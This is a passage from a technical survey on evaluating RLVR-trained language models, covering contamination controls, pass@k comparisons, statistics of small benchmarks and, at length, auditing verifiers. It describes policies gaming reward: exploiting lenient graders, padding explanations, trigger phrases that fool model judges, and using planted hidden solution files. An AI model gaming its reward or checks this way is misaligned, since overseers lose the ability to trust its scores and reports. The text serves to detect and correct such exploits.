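| Test | New ability | Elicitation | Recall | Format | Exploit that the grader shares |
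|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same run with random rewards | No gain | Possible gain | Possible gain on leaked problems | Possible gain | No gain |
| Same run with a format reward | Little gain | Possible gain | Possible gain on leaked problems | Full gain | Little gain |
| Second model family | Gain | Gain if it has a similar habit | Gain if the problems leaked there too | Gain if its format starts out poor | Gain if it finds the exploit |
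| Starting model under its best prompt | Gap remains | Gap shrinks | Gap may shrink | Gap closes | Gap remains |
| Problems written after the data cutoff | Gain persists | Gain persists | Gain vanishes | Gain persists | Gain persists |
| Altered numbers or wording | Gain persists | Gain persists | Gain shrinks | Gain persists | Gain usually persists |
| pass@k at large k | Rises | Flat or falls | Flat if the starting model sometimes recalls the answer | Flat if it sometimes uses the format | Can rise |
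| Gains and losses per problem | Gains on problems it never solved before | Gains on problems it solved occasionally | Gains on problems it can complete from a fragment | Gains where the grader rejected right answers | Gains on problems it still can't solve |

### Runs with uninformative rewards

A control run changes only the reward and keeps the starting model, problems, prompt and number of steps the same. Shao and colleagues used such runs to show that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could gain over 20 points without correct rewards.

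*Olmo 3* reports that the same control, run to check for leaks, produced no gain. With correct rewards, pass@1 on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose sharply in the first couple of hundred steps, then slowly.

The two runs suggest that the AIME gain depended on correct rewards. They are weaker evidence about leaks, because some models barely respond to random rewards. Mao and colleagues call a model "receptive" if correct rewards improve it and random ones hardly do. OLMo-2 late in pretraining and SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model from another developer, were both receptive on arithmetic that couldn't have leaked. If Olmo 3's base model was also receptive, random rewards might not have brought out leaked answers it had memorized.

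The number of control runs matters too. At the OLMo-2 checkpoint where random rewards helped most, only four of eight runs made large gains. At that rate, a single control run would fail to show the effect half the time, and five runs would all fail to show it about 3 percent of the time.

Generated problems make the control easier to interpret because they rule out recall. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), a study of models that generate their own rewards, used 375,000 synthetic arithmetic expressions. Random rewards did not improve the model and often made it worse, so the gains from the study's own method must have depended on information in its rewards.

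### Other models and better prompts

Testing a second model family can show whether a result depends on one model's training history, but the choice of family matters. When Yan and colleagues trained three newer or unrelated models on incorrect rewards, Qwen3-8B improved substantially on six benchmarks, while scores for Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B stayed low. Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 come from the same company and may share training data, so finding the same effect in both adds little evidence. Llama and OLMo are more independent, but they were also much weaker at mathematics. Their flat results could mean either that no test problems had leaked into their training data or that they had little mathematical ability to elicit.

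Training the second model family with correct rewards helps to distinguish a model that hasn't seen the test problems from one that doesn't respond to the training. On the arithmetic problems that Wu and colleagues generated, where only correct rewards gave Qwen steady gains, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed to beat the best of its 16 initial attempts even with correct rewards. Its failure to gain from random rewards is therefore weak evidence about whether test problems leaked into its training data.

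*Mirage or Method?* varies both the task and the model. It groups combinations of the two by whether the model shows signs of contamination and by how strong its pass@k is before training. Because some combinations had strong pass@k and no signs of contamination, the study could show that spurious rewards can work without contamination. No combination was both contaminated and weak, so the study can't show whether contamination would be enough for spurious rewards to work without existing ability.

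The starting model should also be tested with its best prompt, as the audits of underreported starting scores showed. The Olmo 3 team chose a simple prompt for each domain by measuring the base model's pass@k before training. It also removed the instruction to box answers from its evaluation prompts to bring them closer to the training prompts. These choices reduce how much of the later gain can come from learning an unfamiliar template.

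### How much a small benchmark can show

These comparisons often come down to a few problems. Suppose a benchmark has N problems, the policy solves problem i with probability s_i, and the team samples m responses to each. If the problems are a random draw from a larger pool, the variance of the score is

Var(s_i) / N + mean of s_i(1 − s_i) / (N × m)

Sampling more responses per problem shrinks only the term that contains m. The other term comes from the choice of problems. At 50 percent accuracy, that term is largest when the policy always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The standard error is then 9.1 percentage points on 30 problems and 2.2 on 500, however many responses the team samples.

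Most policies are less extreme. If the s_i are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the standard error on 30 problems is 9.1 points with one response per problem, 5.8 with ten and 5.4 with 64. Sampling more than about ten responses per problem therefore reduces the error only slightly, and reducing it much further requires more problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues also recommend at least ten responses per problem for small benchmarks.

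Comparing a policy before and after training is less noisy because both snapshots face the same problems. The strength of the evidence depends on how many results changed and in which direction. In the run by Cui and colleagues described at the start, the AIME 2024 score rose from one problem to six. Even if the policy lost none, five changes would all go the same way about 6 percent of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. In the same run, the MATH-500 score rose by 35 problems. If that increase came from 60 gains and 25 losses, it would be almost four standard errors from an even split.

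None of this accounts for differences between training runs. Mao and colleagues trained one OLMo-2 checkpoint four times with correct rewards, and the final scores ranged from 61.5 to 90.5 percent.

Evaluation settings can matter as much as training. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are, moved a model's average accuracy by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which cuts off unlikely tokens, moved it by up to 8 points. Running the same model on five computing clusters changed AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. A control run evaluated on different hardware could therefore differ from the real run by two AIME problems because of the hardware alone.

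### New and altered problems

Problems written after a model's data cutoff can't have leaked into its training data. The cutoff has to cover everything the model learned from, including solutions written by other, possibly newer models. A benchmark is fresh only for models with earlier cutoffs, so AIME 2025 was new to Qwen2.5-Math but isn't new to a model trained in 2026. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich, therefore tests models on competitions soon after they take place. Even these tests don't rule out every kind of recall, because a new competition problem can still closely resemble an old one.

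A lower score on new problems doesn't by itself show that a model had memorised the old ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues report that models trained by reinforcement learning did significantly worse on AIME 2025 than on older tests. They liken this to overfitting, but the newer exam may just be harder. Comparing how much training raised scores on the old and new tests is more informative.

The results in *Olmo 3* allow that comparison for the last stage of training, reinforcement learning on a mix of chat, math and code.

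| Model | AIME 2024 before and after | Gain | AIME 2025 before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 35.2% → 67.8% | 32.6 | 23.3% → 57.9% | 34.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 23.5% → 44.3% | 20.8 | 20.4% → 32.5% | 12.1 |

The larger model gained about as much on the newer exam, AIME 2025, as on the older one, which would be unexpected if its gains came from recalling older problems. The smaller model gained 8.7 points less on the newer exam. If gains on individual problems have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of that difference is 7.7 points, so the difference may well be due to chance. AIME 2025 is also a weak control because it took place several months before these models came out.

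Altering an old problem gives a closer comparison than replacing it. The problem about 2^24 has the answer 7. Changing the number to 2^36 makes the answer 8, because 36 has eight divisors above 1. A policy that remembers only the 7 will then fail, but one that remembers the worked solution may adapt it. The team could also keep the number and reword the question, by asking how many ways 2^24 can be written as a^n, where a is a positive integer and n is an integer above 1. The answer is still 7. This version tests whether the policy depends on recognising the original text, but a policy that recognises the problem despite the new wording can repeat the stored answer.

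Changing the numbers can also change the difficulty, since 36 has more divisors that a solver could miss. The team should check whether the *gain from training*, not just the score, is smaller on the altered problems. Even a gain that survives doesn't prove the model is clean. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's deliberate-leak experiment, contaminated models kept part of their advantage on altered versions of the leaked problems.

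Altered numbers won't expose every bad method either. The flawed way of counting divisors described earlier gives the right answer for 2^36 too.

### Whether the starting model catches up

New problems can rule out recall, but a policy may solve them with abilities it already had. To test this, researchers give the starting model many more attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared pass@k before and after RLVR for Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and for Llama-3.1-8B. The trained models scored higher at small k, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, for example, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

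Two invented problems show how the curves can cross.

| | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 40% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 21% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 61% |

Training has made the policy much more useful for anyone who wants a single answer, but it now rarely finds a solution to B.

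Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in the accuracy on individual problems. After training, the number of problems the policy solved almost every time rose, but so did the number it never solved. On AIME 2024, the starting model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained policy could. The researchers conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, stayed well above the starting model at every k.

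But a high pass@k doesn't always reflect an ability to solve problems. A program that picked one of AIME's 1,000 possible answers at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1 percent but a pass@1024 of 64 percent and a pass@8192 of 99.97 percent. A starting model with more varied answers could therefore overtake a trained one partly through lucky guesses.

Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5 percent of the time. On GSM8K, the starting model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, it did so for five of six, leaving out an ambiguous case. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but six problems are too few to say how much it contributes. Code benchmarks showed the same crossover, and programs are hard to guess, although lenient tests can still accept wrong ones.

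Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter count in reply. It put the trained model ahead on AIME at every k, but it depends on the unreliable judge discussed earlier.

### Gains hidden by losses

Pass@k can also fall even though the policy has learned to solve new problems, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 20 passes through the MATH training set. This raised pass@1 on MATH-500 from 64.5 to 77.5 percent, while pass@256 fell from 96.2 to 93.0 percent, a net loss of 16 problems. But some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training.

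They attribute the losses to training too long on problems the policy can already solve. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)^256, or practically 100 percent. More training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can't noticeably raise pass@256. It also narrows the range of solutions the policy tries, which can make it fail on other problems it used to solve. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

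The researchers then updated the policy only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. GRPO produces no update from such groups, so they used a rule that lowers the probability of every failed response. Pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the difficult benchmarks. A refined version of this method matched or beat the starting model on all four benchmarks, but the margins were small. The largest was three problems on AIME 2025, where pass@256 rose from 53.3 to 63.3 percent.

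A model that fails a problem 256 times could still have a success rate as high as 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the true rate is 0.2 percent, there is a 24 percent chance that the same model will fail all of its first 256 attempts and then succeed at least once in the next 256. A team that looks only at problems the starting model failed will therefore see gains even if training did nothing. Sampling the starting model again on those problems shows how many gains to expect without training.

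In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted gains and losses across mathematics and other tasks, mostly with thousands of attempts per question. A question counts as solved if at least one attempt passes.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
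| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

All four models lost more questions than they gained, although the difference for Phi4 could be chance. The counts also show changes that an average would hide. On one set of logic questions, a model solved 12 before training and 12 afterwards, but only 10 of the solved questions were the same.

ProRL solved 48 problems that its starting model had not, 39 of them outside mathematics. The starting model was given so many attempts that it solved 1,411 of the 1,547 questions on the mathematics benchmarks, which left little room to show new ability. ProRL solved nine of the remaining 136. On some generated puzzles, ProRL stayed ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts tested, which is better evidence that RLVR can extend what a model solves.

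*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) offers a theory of why gains come with losses. In Liu's model, the policy chooses among a fixed set of strategies, each with a fixed probability of solving each problem. Training only changes how often the policy chooses each strategy. If each strategy has some problems that only it can solve, any update that raises pass@1 must make at least one problem harder to solve. If the hardest problems also depend on strategies that do worse than average overall, the starting model must overtake the trained one on pass@k at large k.

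The loss isn't inevitable when those conditions fail. A versatile strategy that does nearly as well as each specialist can become dominant without hurting performance on any problem. Liu concludes that reinforcement can't extend a model's reasoning without some loss, but much of that conclusion follows from assuming fixed success rates, which prevents the policy from getting better at a strategy or learning a new one.

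*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit to the training method. It argues that standard RLVR cannot learn from problems on which every rollout fails, but that a curriculum can overcome this.

Even a rise in pass@k can be elicitation if k is small. The Olmo 3 paper reports that pass@32 on AIME improved during training and concludes that RLVR took the model beyond its initial capabilities. But if a model already solves a problem in 1 percent of its responses and training raises that to 5 percent, pass@32 on that problem rises from 28 to 81 percent.

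### Why these tests don't clear the verifier

A grader can have the same flaw on new problems as on old ones. New problems are also often harder, so the policy gives more wrong answers that the grader could accept. Suppose the grader accepts 20 percent of wrong answers, and the policy solves 80 percent of an old benchmark but only 30 percent of a new one. True accuracy is 50 points lower on the new benchmark, but the score is only 40 points lower (44 percent instead of 84), so the policy seems to generalise better than it does.

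A random-reward control can't rule out a learned verifier exploit. The policy can't learn the exploit from random rewards, so the exploit will raise the score only in the real run, where the gain looks like the result of training on correct rewards. Repeating the run with a second model family doesn't rule out an exploit either, because that model may learn the same one from the same verifier.

Exploits inflate pass@k more when k is large. If 2 percent of a policy's responses to a problem it can't solve contain an exploit that the verifier accepts, pass@1 on that problem is only 2 percent, but pass@256 is 99.4 percent. An exploit that works on every problem could make almost every unsolved problem count as newly solved, which would look the same as a large gain in ability.

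This can matter even when the grader's flaw is small. Chen, Zheng and colleagues counted a response as correct if *any* of its boxed answers matched the reference. They describe this as relaxing only where the answer may appear, and it did help the starting model, which often misplaced its answers. But if the reference answer is 7, a response that boxes 7 and then finishes with 6 also passes, and one such response in 256 attempts is enough for the problem to count as solved.

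Accepted responses to newly solved problems therefore most need checking by hand. For ProRL, that would mean reading solutions to 48 questions.

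## Tests aimed at the verifier

Control runs and fresh problems can show where a gain in accuracy came from, but not how many rewarded answers were wrong. To find that out, a team has to check rewarded answers against something more reliable than the verifier. This is usually an oracle grader, a slower or more expensive grader that the team trusts more and runs alongside the verifier. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o this way.

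### Wrong answers among the rewarded ones

The most direct measurement is the wrong-but-rewarded share. The team samples answers from a checkpoint, keeps those the verifier accepts, and has the oracle grade them. The answers have to come from the checkpoint itself, and the team has to repeat the measurement throughout training, because a verifier's error rate changes with what the policy submits. Egashira and colleagues could track the share over training because they graded all 256 rollouts in each step with both the flawed verifier and an exact one.

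A single figure for the whole benchmark can hide an exploit. Suppose the benchmark for the hypothetical policy with a 14.6 percent share is half easy problems and half hard ones, and the verifier accepts 20 percent of wrong answers in each half.

| | Easy half | Hard half | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Correct and accepted | 86.4% | 19.2% | 52.8% |
| Wrong and accepted | 2.0% | 16.0% | 9.0% |
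| Wrong-but-rewarded share | 2.3% | 45.5% | 14.6% |

Nearly half of the rewarded answers to hard problems are wrong, but a team that audited only easy problems would see little cause for concern. The team should classify problems as easy or hard by how often the starting model solved them, as judged by the oracle. If it used the trained policy's scores instead, a successful exploit would make hard problems look easy.

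The wrong-but-rewarded share among newly rewarded answers is also worth reporting separately, since these answers show what the latest stretch of training has added. The exploitation rate that Mahmoud and colleagues measured on medical rubrics is a version of this figure. It needs a baseline, because an answer can be newly rewarded by chance. Such answers come mostly from problems on which the policy is unreliable, so the share tends to be high even if nothing has changed. The baseline can be measured by sampling the earlier checkpoint twice and treating the second sample as if it came from a later one.

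### How many answers to check

If 14.6 percent of rewarded answers are wrong, a random sample of 300 should contain about 44 wrong ones. The standard error is √(0.146 × 0.854 / 300), or 2.0 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 10.6 to 18.6 percent. That is precise enough to distinguish the trained policy from the starting model, for which 1.6 percent of rewarded answers were wrong.

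If a sample of 300 rewarded answers contains no wrong ones, the true share of wrong answers among rewarded answers could still be as high as about 1 percent. At that rate, the chance of drawing 300 correct answers is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The limit is looser for any subgroup. About 85 of the 300 answers would come from the hard half of the benchmark, and finding no errors among them would only limit the share there to about 3.5 percent.

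These figures assume that the answers are independent, but answers to the same problem are not. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of rule-based checkers in which errors within a group of eight rollouts had a correlation of 0.53. If false positives were correlated as strongly, 300 answers drawn eight at a time would give about as much information as 64 independent ones, and the interval above would widen to roughly 6 to 23 percent. Checking one answer per problem avoids this problem.

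Zhang had the same problem with the audit of 2,821 suspect programs, which estimated that 47.6 percent of them were wrong. The margin of error would be about 2 points if the programs were independent, but some came from the same task. Allowing for that gives an interval of 36.4 to 60.5 percent.

Small samples can also make a flawed verifier look sound. Before training, Zhang checked for leaky tasks by sampling 16 programs per task from the starting model. This check predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward suspect programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80 in the main model family. But in each of the three families, there was one task with no suspect programs in the initial sample where more than half of the programs later rewarded failed the stricter tests. On each of those tasks, at most four of the 16 initial programs had passed the lenient tests, and finding no errors among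 four programs is compatible with a true error rate of 60 percent.

An audit of this size will usually miss a rare exploit. If one rewarded answer in 1,000 uses it, a sample of 300 has a 74 percent chance of containing none, and the team would need to check about 3,000 answers for a 95 percent chance of finding one. Training draws far more samples. With 512 rollouts per step, as in R1-Zero's training, and half of them rewarded, the policy would be rewarded for the exploit about 250 times in 1,000 steps.

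The team is more likely to find verifier errors if it checks more of the answers that look suspicious, such as those on which two checkers disagree. To estimate the overall share of errors from such a sample, it has to weight each answer by the inverse of its probability of selection. If it checks every disputed answer and a tenth of the others, each error found among the others counts as ten.

### Regrading the same answers after a repair

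An audit shows how many rewarded answers are wrong, but not which flaw made the verifier accept them. If the team suspects a particular flaw, it can save a checkpoint's answers, repair the verifier and grade the same answers again. Only the verifier has changed, so any drop in the score comes from the repair.

Suppose the invented policy's verifier accepts any box that contains the right answer, and the repair makes it reject a list of candidates when the question has one answer. On 1,000 saved answers, the share of wrong answers it accepts falls from 20 percent to 2 percent.

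| | Starting model | Trained policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the old verifier | 36.6% | 61.8% | 25.2 points |
| Score with the repaired verifier | 36.3% | 53.7% | 17.4 points |
| Part of the score that depended on the flaw | 0.3 points | 8.1 points | 7.8 points |

The second column shows that 8.1 points of the trained policy's score depended on the flaw. The starting model might have benefited just as much, so regrading its answers is also needed to tell whether the policy learned to use the flaw. The flaw contributed only about 0.3 points before training, so 7.8 points of the gain came from an exploit that grew during the run.

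The repair can introduce errors. If the new rule also rejects 11 correct answers, for example because it treats a coordinate pair as a list, the score falls by 9.2 points and the drop overstates the exploit. The team can correct for this by reading the 92 answers whose verdict changed, which is much less work than auditing all 618 accepted ones.

That reading calls for caution because an early check of Zhang's labels did not support the audit's verdict on six of 20 programs it had classed as wrong. Zhang's estimate of the share of suspect programs that were really wrong fell from 69 to 60 and then 48 percent as the audit rules improved.

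If the score doesn't drop, those answers didn't depend on that flaw. The policy may still exploit a different flaw, or exploit the same one only on problems unlike those in the benchmark, as in the earlier example of off-by-one answers and AIME. The team should therefore regrade saved training rollouts as well as benchmark answers.

A team can decide which flaws to repair by testing the verifier on answers already known to be correct or incorrect. For mathematics, these might include near misses, lists, empty boxes and correct answers in unusual notation. Before training on their access-control task, Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each flawed verifier preferred the worse of two, counting ties as half. The rate was 0.504, no better than chance, for the verifier that checked only the decision, and 0.208 for the one that the policy later exploited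 by padding.

The probe also recorded whether each verifier tended to score too high or too low. This tendency, combined with how often all rollouts earned the same reward in a short pilot run, predicted the type of failure training would produce. But the amount of damage varied between implementations, and five planned attempts to explain the variation did not make it predictable.

Researchers can also count exploits by planting flaws. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave language models text games with deliberate weaknesses, such as a hidden file containing the solution, and used a program to record every time a model exploited one. The 12 models exploited a weakness in 17.2 percent of trials on average, and harder games generally led to more exploitation. But a model's behaviour with one kind of weakness didn't predict its behaviour with another,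 so ignoring a planted flaw is weak evidence that a policy ignores the verifier's real ones. The experiment also didn't train the models.

### Resuming training with the repaired verifier

Regrading shows how much of the current score depended on the flaw. To test whether the policy can do without the flaw, the team can resume training from the same checkpoint with the repaired verifier. A second run should continue with the old verifier for comparison, and the repaired verifier should grade both runs. The invented policy would start this test at 53.7 percent.

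| Score after training resumes | Likely explanation | Other possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs quickly towards 61.8% | The policy could solve many of the affected problems but had been using the exploit instead | It has found a new exploit |
| Stays near 53.7% | The exploit mostly replaced wrong answers that the verifier would otherwise have rejected | The affected problems provide no learning signal |
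| Falls well below 53.7% | The repaired verifier rewards something harmful, or the resumed run is unstable | The policy had already begun to deteriorate |

If the score holds, the remaining accuracy doesn't depend on rewarding the exploit, but the policy may not have unlearned it. If all eight rollouts on a hard problem use the exploit, the repaired verifier rejects all eight and GRPO doesn't update the policy on that problem. The policy learns to avoid the exploit only on problems where some of its other answers succeed.

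The closest evidence comes from runs in which Egashira and colleagues alternated between a flawed verifier and an accurate one. The policy often kept its trigger phrase, since an accurate verifier doesn't penalize a harmless one. In the run where the trigger was "python", using the accurate verifier for one step in ten only slowed the collapse, while using it for every second step prevented it. These runs show that true accuracy can recover while the exploit remains available, but they kept returning to the flawed verifier, so they don't show what a permanent repair would do. To check for a remaining exploit, the team can run the resumed policy's answers through the old verifier and see how many wrong ones it still accepts.

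A repaired verifier can also have new exploits. Gupta and Joshi describe researchers who retrained a language-model judge to reject phrases that had fooled it. The average number of false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the runs collapsed because of them. A new search still found phrases that made the retrained judges accept between 8.75 and 31 percent of wrong answers. A run resumed after a repair therefore needs the same audits as the original run.

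A verifier flaw can inflate the reward without damaging the policy, as the lenient tests did in Zhang's code experiment, so a large drop after regrading doesn't imply that the policy was damaged.

### Why the training record is not enough

All of these tests use information from outside the training run. Moya and colleagues use a simplified model of RLVR to explain why the tests need it. In this model, the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct answer. Training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward in infinitely small steps, so there is no sampling noise.

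Every response is correct, wrong but accepted, or rejected. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the wrong-but-rewarded share. The model tracks the log-odds z = log(q / (1 − q)), which rise and fall with q. Their rate of change is

dz/dt = p(1 − p) × [(h − g)·(g − n) + q‖h − g‖²]

where g, h and n are the directions in which a change to the policy's parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of correct, wrong-but-accepted and rejected responses.

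The first term in the brackets measures a side effect of learning, and is positive if changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also tend to favour accepted errors over correct responses. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so an exploit that is already common adds to its own growth. The share rises when the sum is positive. If the first term is negative enough to outweigh the second, training reduces the share even though the verifier keeps rewarding the errors.

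The simplest case has one problem and three possible responses, one of each type, with a separate parameter for each. The formula then reduces to

dz/dt = (1 − p) × (probability of the accepted error − probability of the correct response)

The accepted error's share falls if the policy gives the correct response 30 percent of the time and the error 10 percent, and rises if those figures are reversed. A real policy uses the same parameters for different problems, so the outcome also depends on how learning on one problem affects the others. Those effects change during training, so a low share at one checkpoint doesn't guarantee a low share later.

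Moya and colleagues also proved that no method using only the training record can guarantee to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct responses rarer. If the verifier always accepts two groups of responses, A and B, the record is the same whether A is correct and B wrong or the reverse. Any update that suppresses B helps in the first case and does harm in the second. Penalties that keep the policy close to its starting point have the same limitation, because they don't depend on which group is correct.

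This rules out a guarantee, but training signals can still be informative when a team knows something about the task. For example, a team does not need an oracle to know that a verifier is wrong to accept an empty box. Sudden shifts in response length or entropy, human review, and confident answers to unanswerable problems can also show the team where to look for exploits.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a more systematic signal in their rubric experiments. At each checkpoint, they had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same responses without the rubric. This difference shrank as the policy absorbed the rubric. It tracked the reference panel's score in all four main runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and under the weak judge it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score stopped improving. An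 answer key doesn't describe good work as a rubric does, so the method doesn't carry over directly to mathematics.

### Using audits to correct training

Moya and colleagues also used audits to change what the policy learns. Each audit reveals whether an accepted response is correct. They use the errors they find to estimate H, the direction in parameter space that most quickly raises the probability of accepted errors. Moving against H makes those errors rarer, but it can also make correct responses rarer, because both depend on the same parameters.

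Their method, projected audit correction, removes the part of H that would change the overall acceptance rate. If R is the direction that most quickly raises acceptance, the correction is

−λ × [H − (R·H / ‖R‖²) R]

where λ sets its strength. To a first approximation, the correction leaves total acceptance unchanged. Since accepted responses are either correct or wrong, any probability it takes from accepted errors goes to correct responses.

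The team tested this on a task that was easy to exploit. The model had to use a lookup table to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, giving a 12-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned a reward. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds, with and without a correction. The table gives averages over five runs for the mixture they studied most closely.

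| Training | Audited share of accepted responses | Correct | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With projected correction | One quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| With unprojected correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| With unprojected correction | One quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

With GRPO alone, the training verifier's acceptance rate on test prompts rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent as the model stopped solving the task. A team that graded the test with that verifier would have seen a 30-point improvement. The projected correction reversed the result with an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing every accepted response.

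Most of the improvement came from the labels. The simpler correction, without the projection, finished slightly ahead at every level of auditing, but projection helped earlier in training. Under full auditing, accuracy on a separate set of prompts reached 85.0 percent by round 5 with projection and 65.6 percent without it.

The exploit was also unusually easy to catch. The researchers had taught the model to use it, so more than half of the accepted responses were wrong before GRPO began. Every audit label was accurate, too. If only one accepted response in 1,000 had been wrong, 293 audits would have had about a one-in-four chance of finding a wrong one. A team that trains on audit labels should also keep some audits out of training, so that it doesn't measure the exploit with the same labels it used to suppress it.

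### When the oracle is wrong

An oracle grader can miss the same errors as the verifier if both use the same answer key. In the wind-speed problem, the key gives 12.8 but the correct answer is 12.7, so even a very careful oracle would reject the correct answer and approve the policy's switch to the wrong one. Someone has to solve a sample of the problems independently to find errors in the key.

Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models made such similar mistakes that together they were equivalent to about two independent votes. They also describe policies that were trained with reasoning models as judges and learned to fool the separate "gold" judge meant to measure their real quality. These policies won 89.6 percent of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. A rising score from such a judge is therefore not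 conclusive either, especially if the judge resembles the verifier.

A stronger policy may also make errors that are harder to spot. Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to distinguish wrong programs that had passed the lenient tests from correct ones, without running them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.89 on programs by a small trained policy but only 0.62 on its own. Another large model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, showed a similar drop. When the two judged each other's programs, the scores stayed between 0.59 and 0.64. This suggests that the programs were hard to judge mainly because of their errors, not because each model favoured its own work, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small bias.

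Math problems with short answers are an easier case because a person can usually tell whether a boxed number matches a trustworthy reference answer. The oracle's weaknesses matter more when answers are long expressions or when the team wants to grade the reasoning.

### What Gupta and Joshi ask papers to report

Gupta and Joshi end their survey with a reporting protocol, published in October 2026. Only some of its items address exploits directly.

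| Theme | What papers should report | Use against exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Its version, settings and coverage, and separately the evaluation grader | Shows whether the benchmark could share the verifier's flaw |
| Verifier errors | False-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, the kind of error, attacks on model-based verifiers, and the rate of invalid responses | Measures exploitable errors and looks for new ones |
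| Training | An oracle's reward beside the training reward, the final and best checkpoints, pass@1 with pass@k, and variation between seeds | The oracle's reward can reveal an exploit as it grows |
| Evaluation | Several model families, random-reward and format-reward runs, recent benchmarks, a contamination test, and results by problem and category | Mainly tests other explanations, though results by problem can show where to audit |
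| Rewards without an answer key | How often the reward agrees with the true answers | Measures wrongly rewarded answers directly |
| Data and release | Checked reference answers, training examples filtered for exploits, and published verdicts and code | Removes some flaws and helps outsiders find others |

The protocol also advises against relying on entropy as a sign of a healthy run.

The item on verifier errors comes closest to the wrong-but-rewarded share, but that share also depends on how often the policy is correct. If a verifier accepts 20 percent of wrong answers and 96 percent of correct ones, wrong answers make up 14.6 percent of rewarded answers for a policy that solves 55 percent of its problems and 1.1 percent for one that solves 95 percent. Papers should therefore report true accuracy along with the verifier's error rates, so that readers can calculate the share.

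Measuring errors only at the start and end of training would also miss a temporary exploit and would not show when a lasting one began. The regrading test needs saved responses from both the starting model and the trained policy, because anyone who discovers a flaw later cannot regrade from published verdicts alone.
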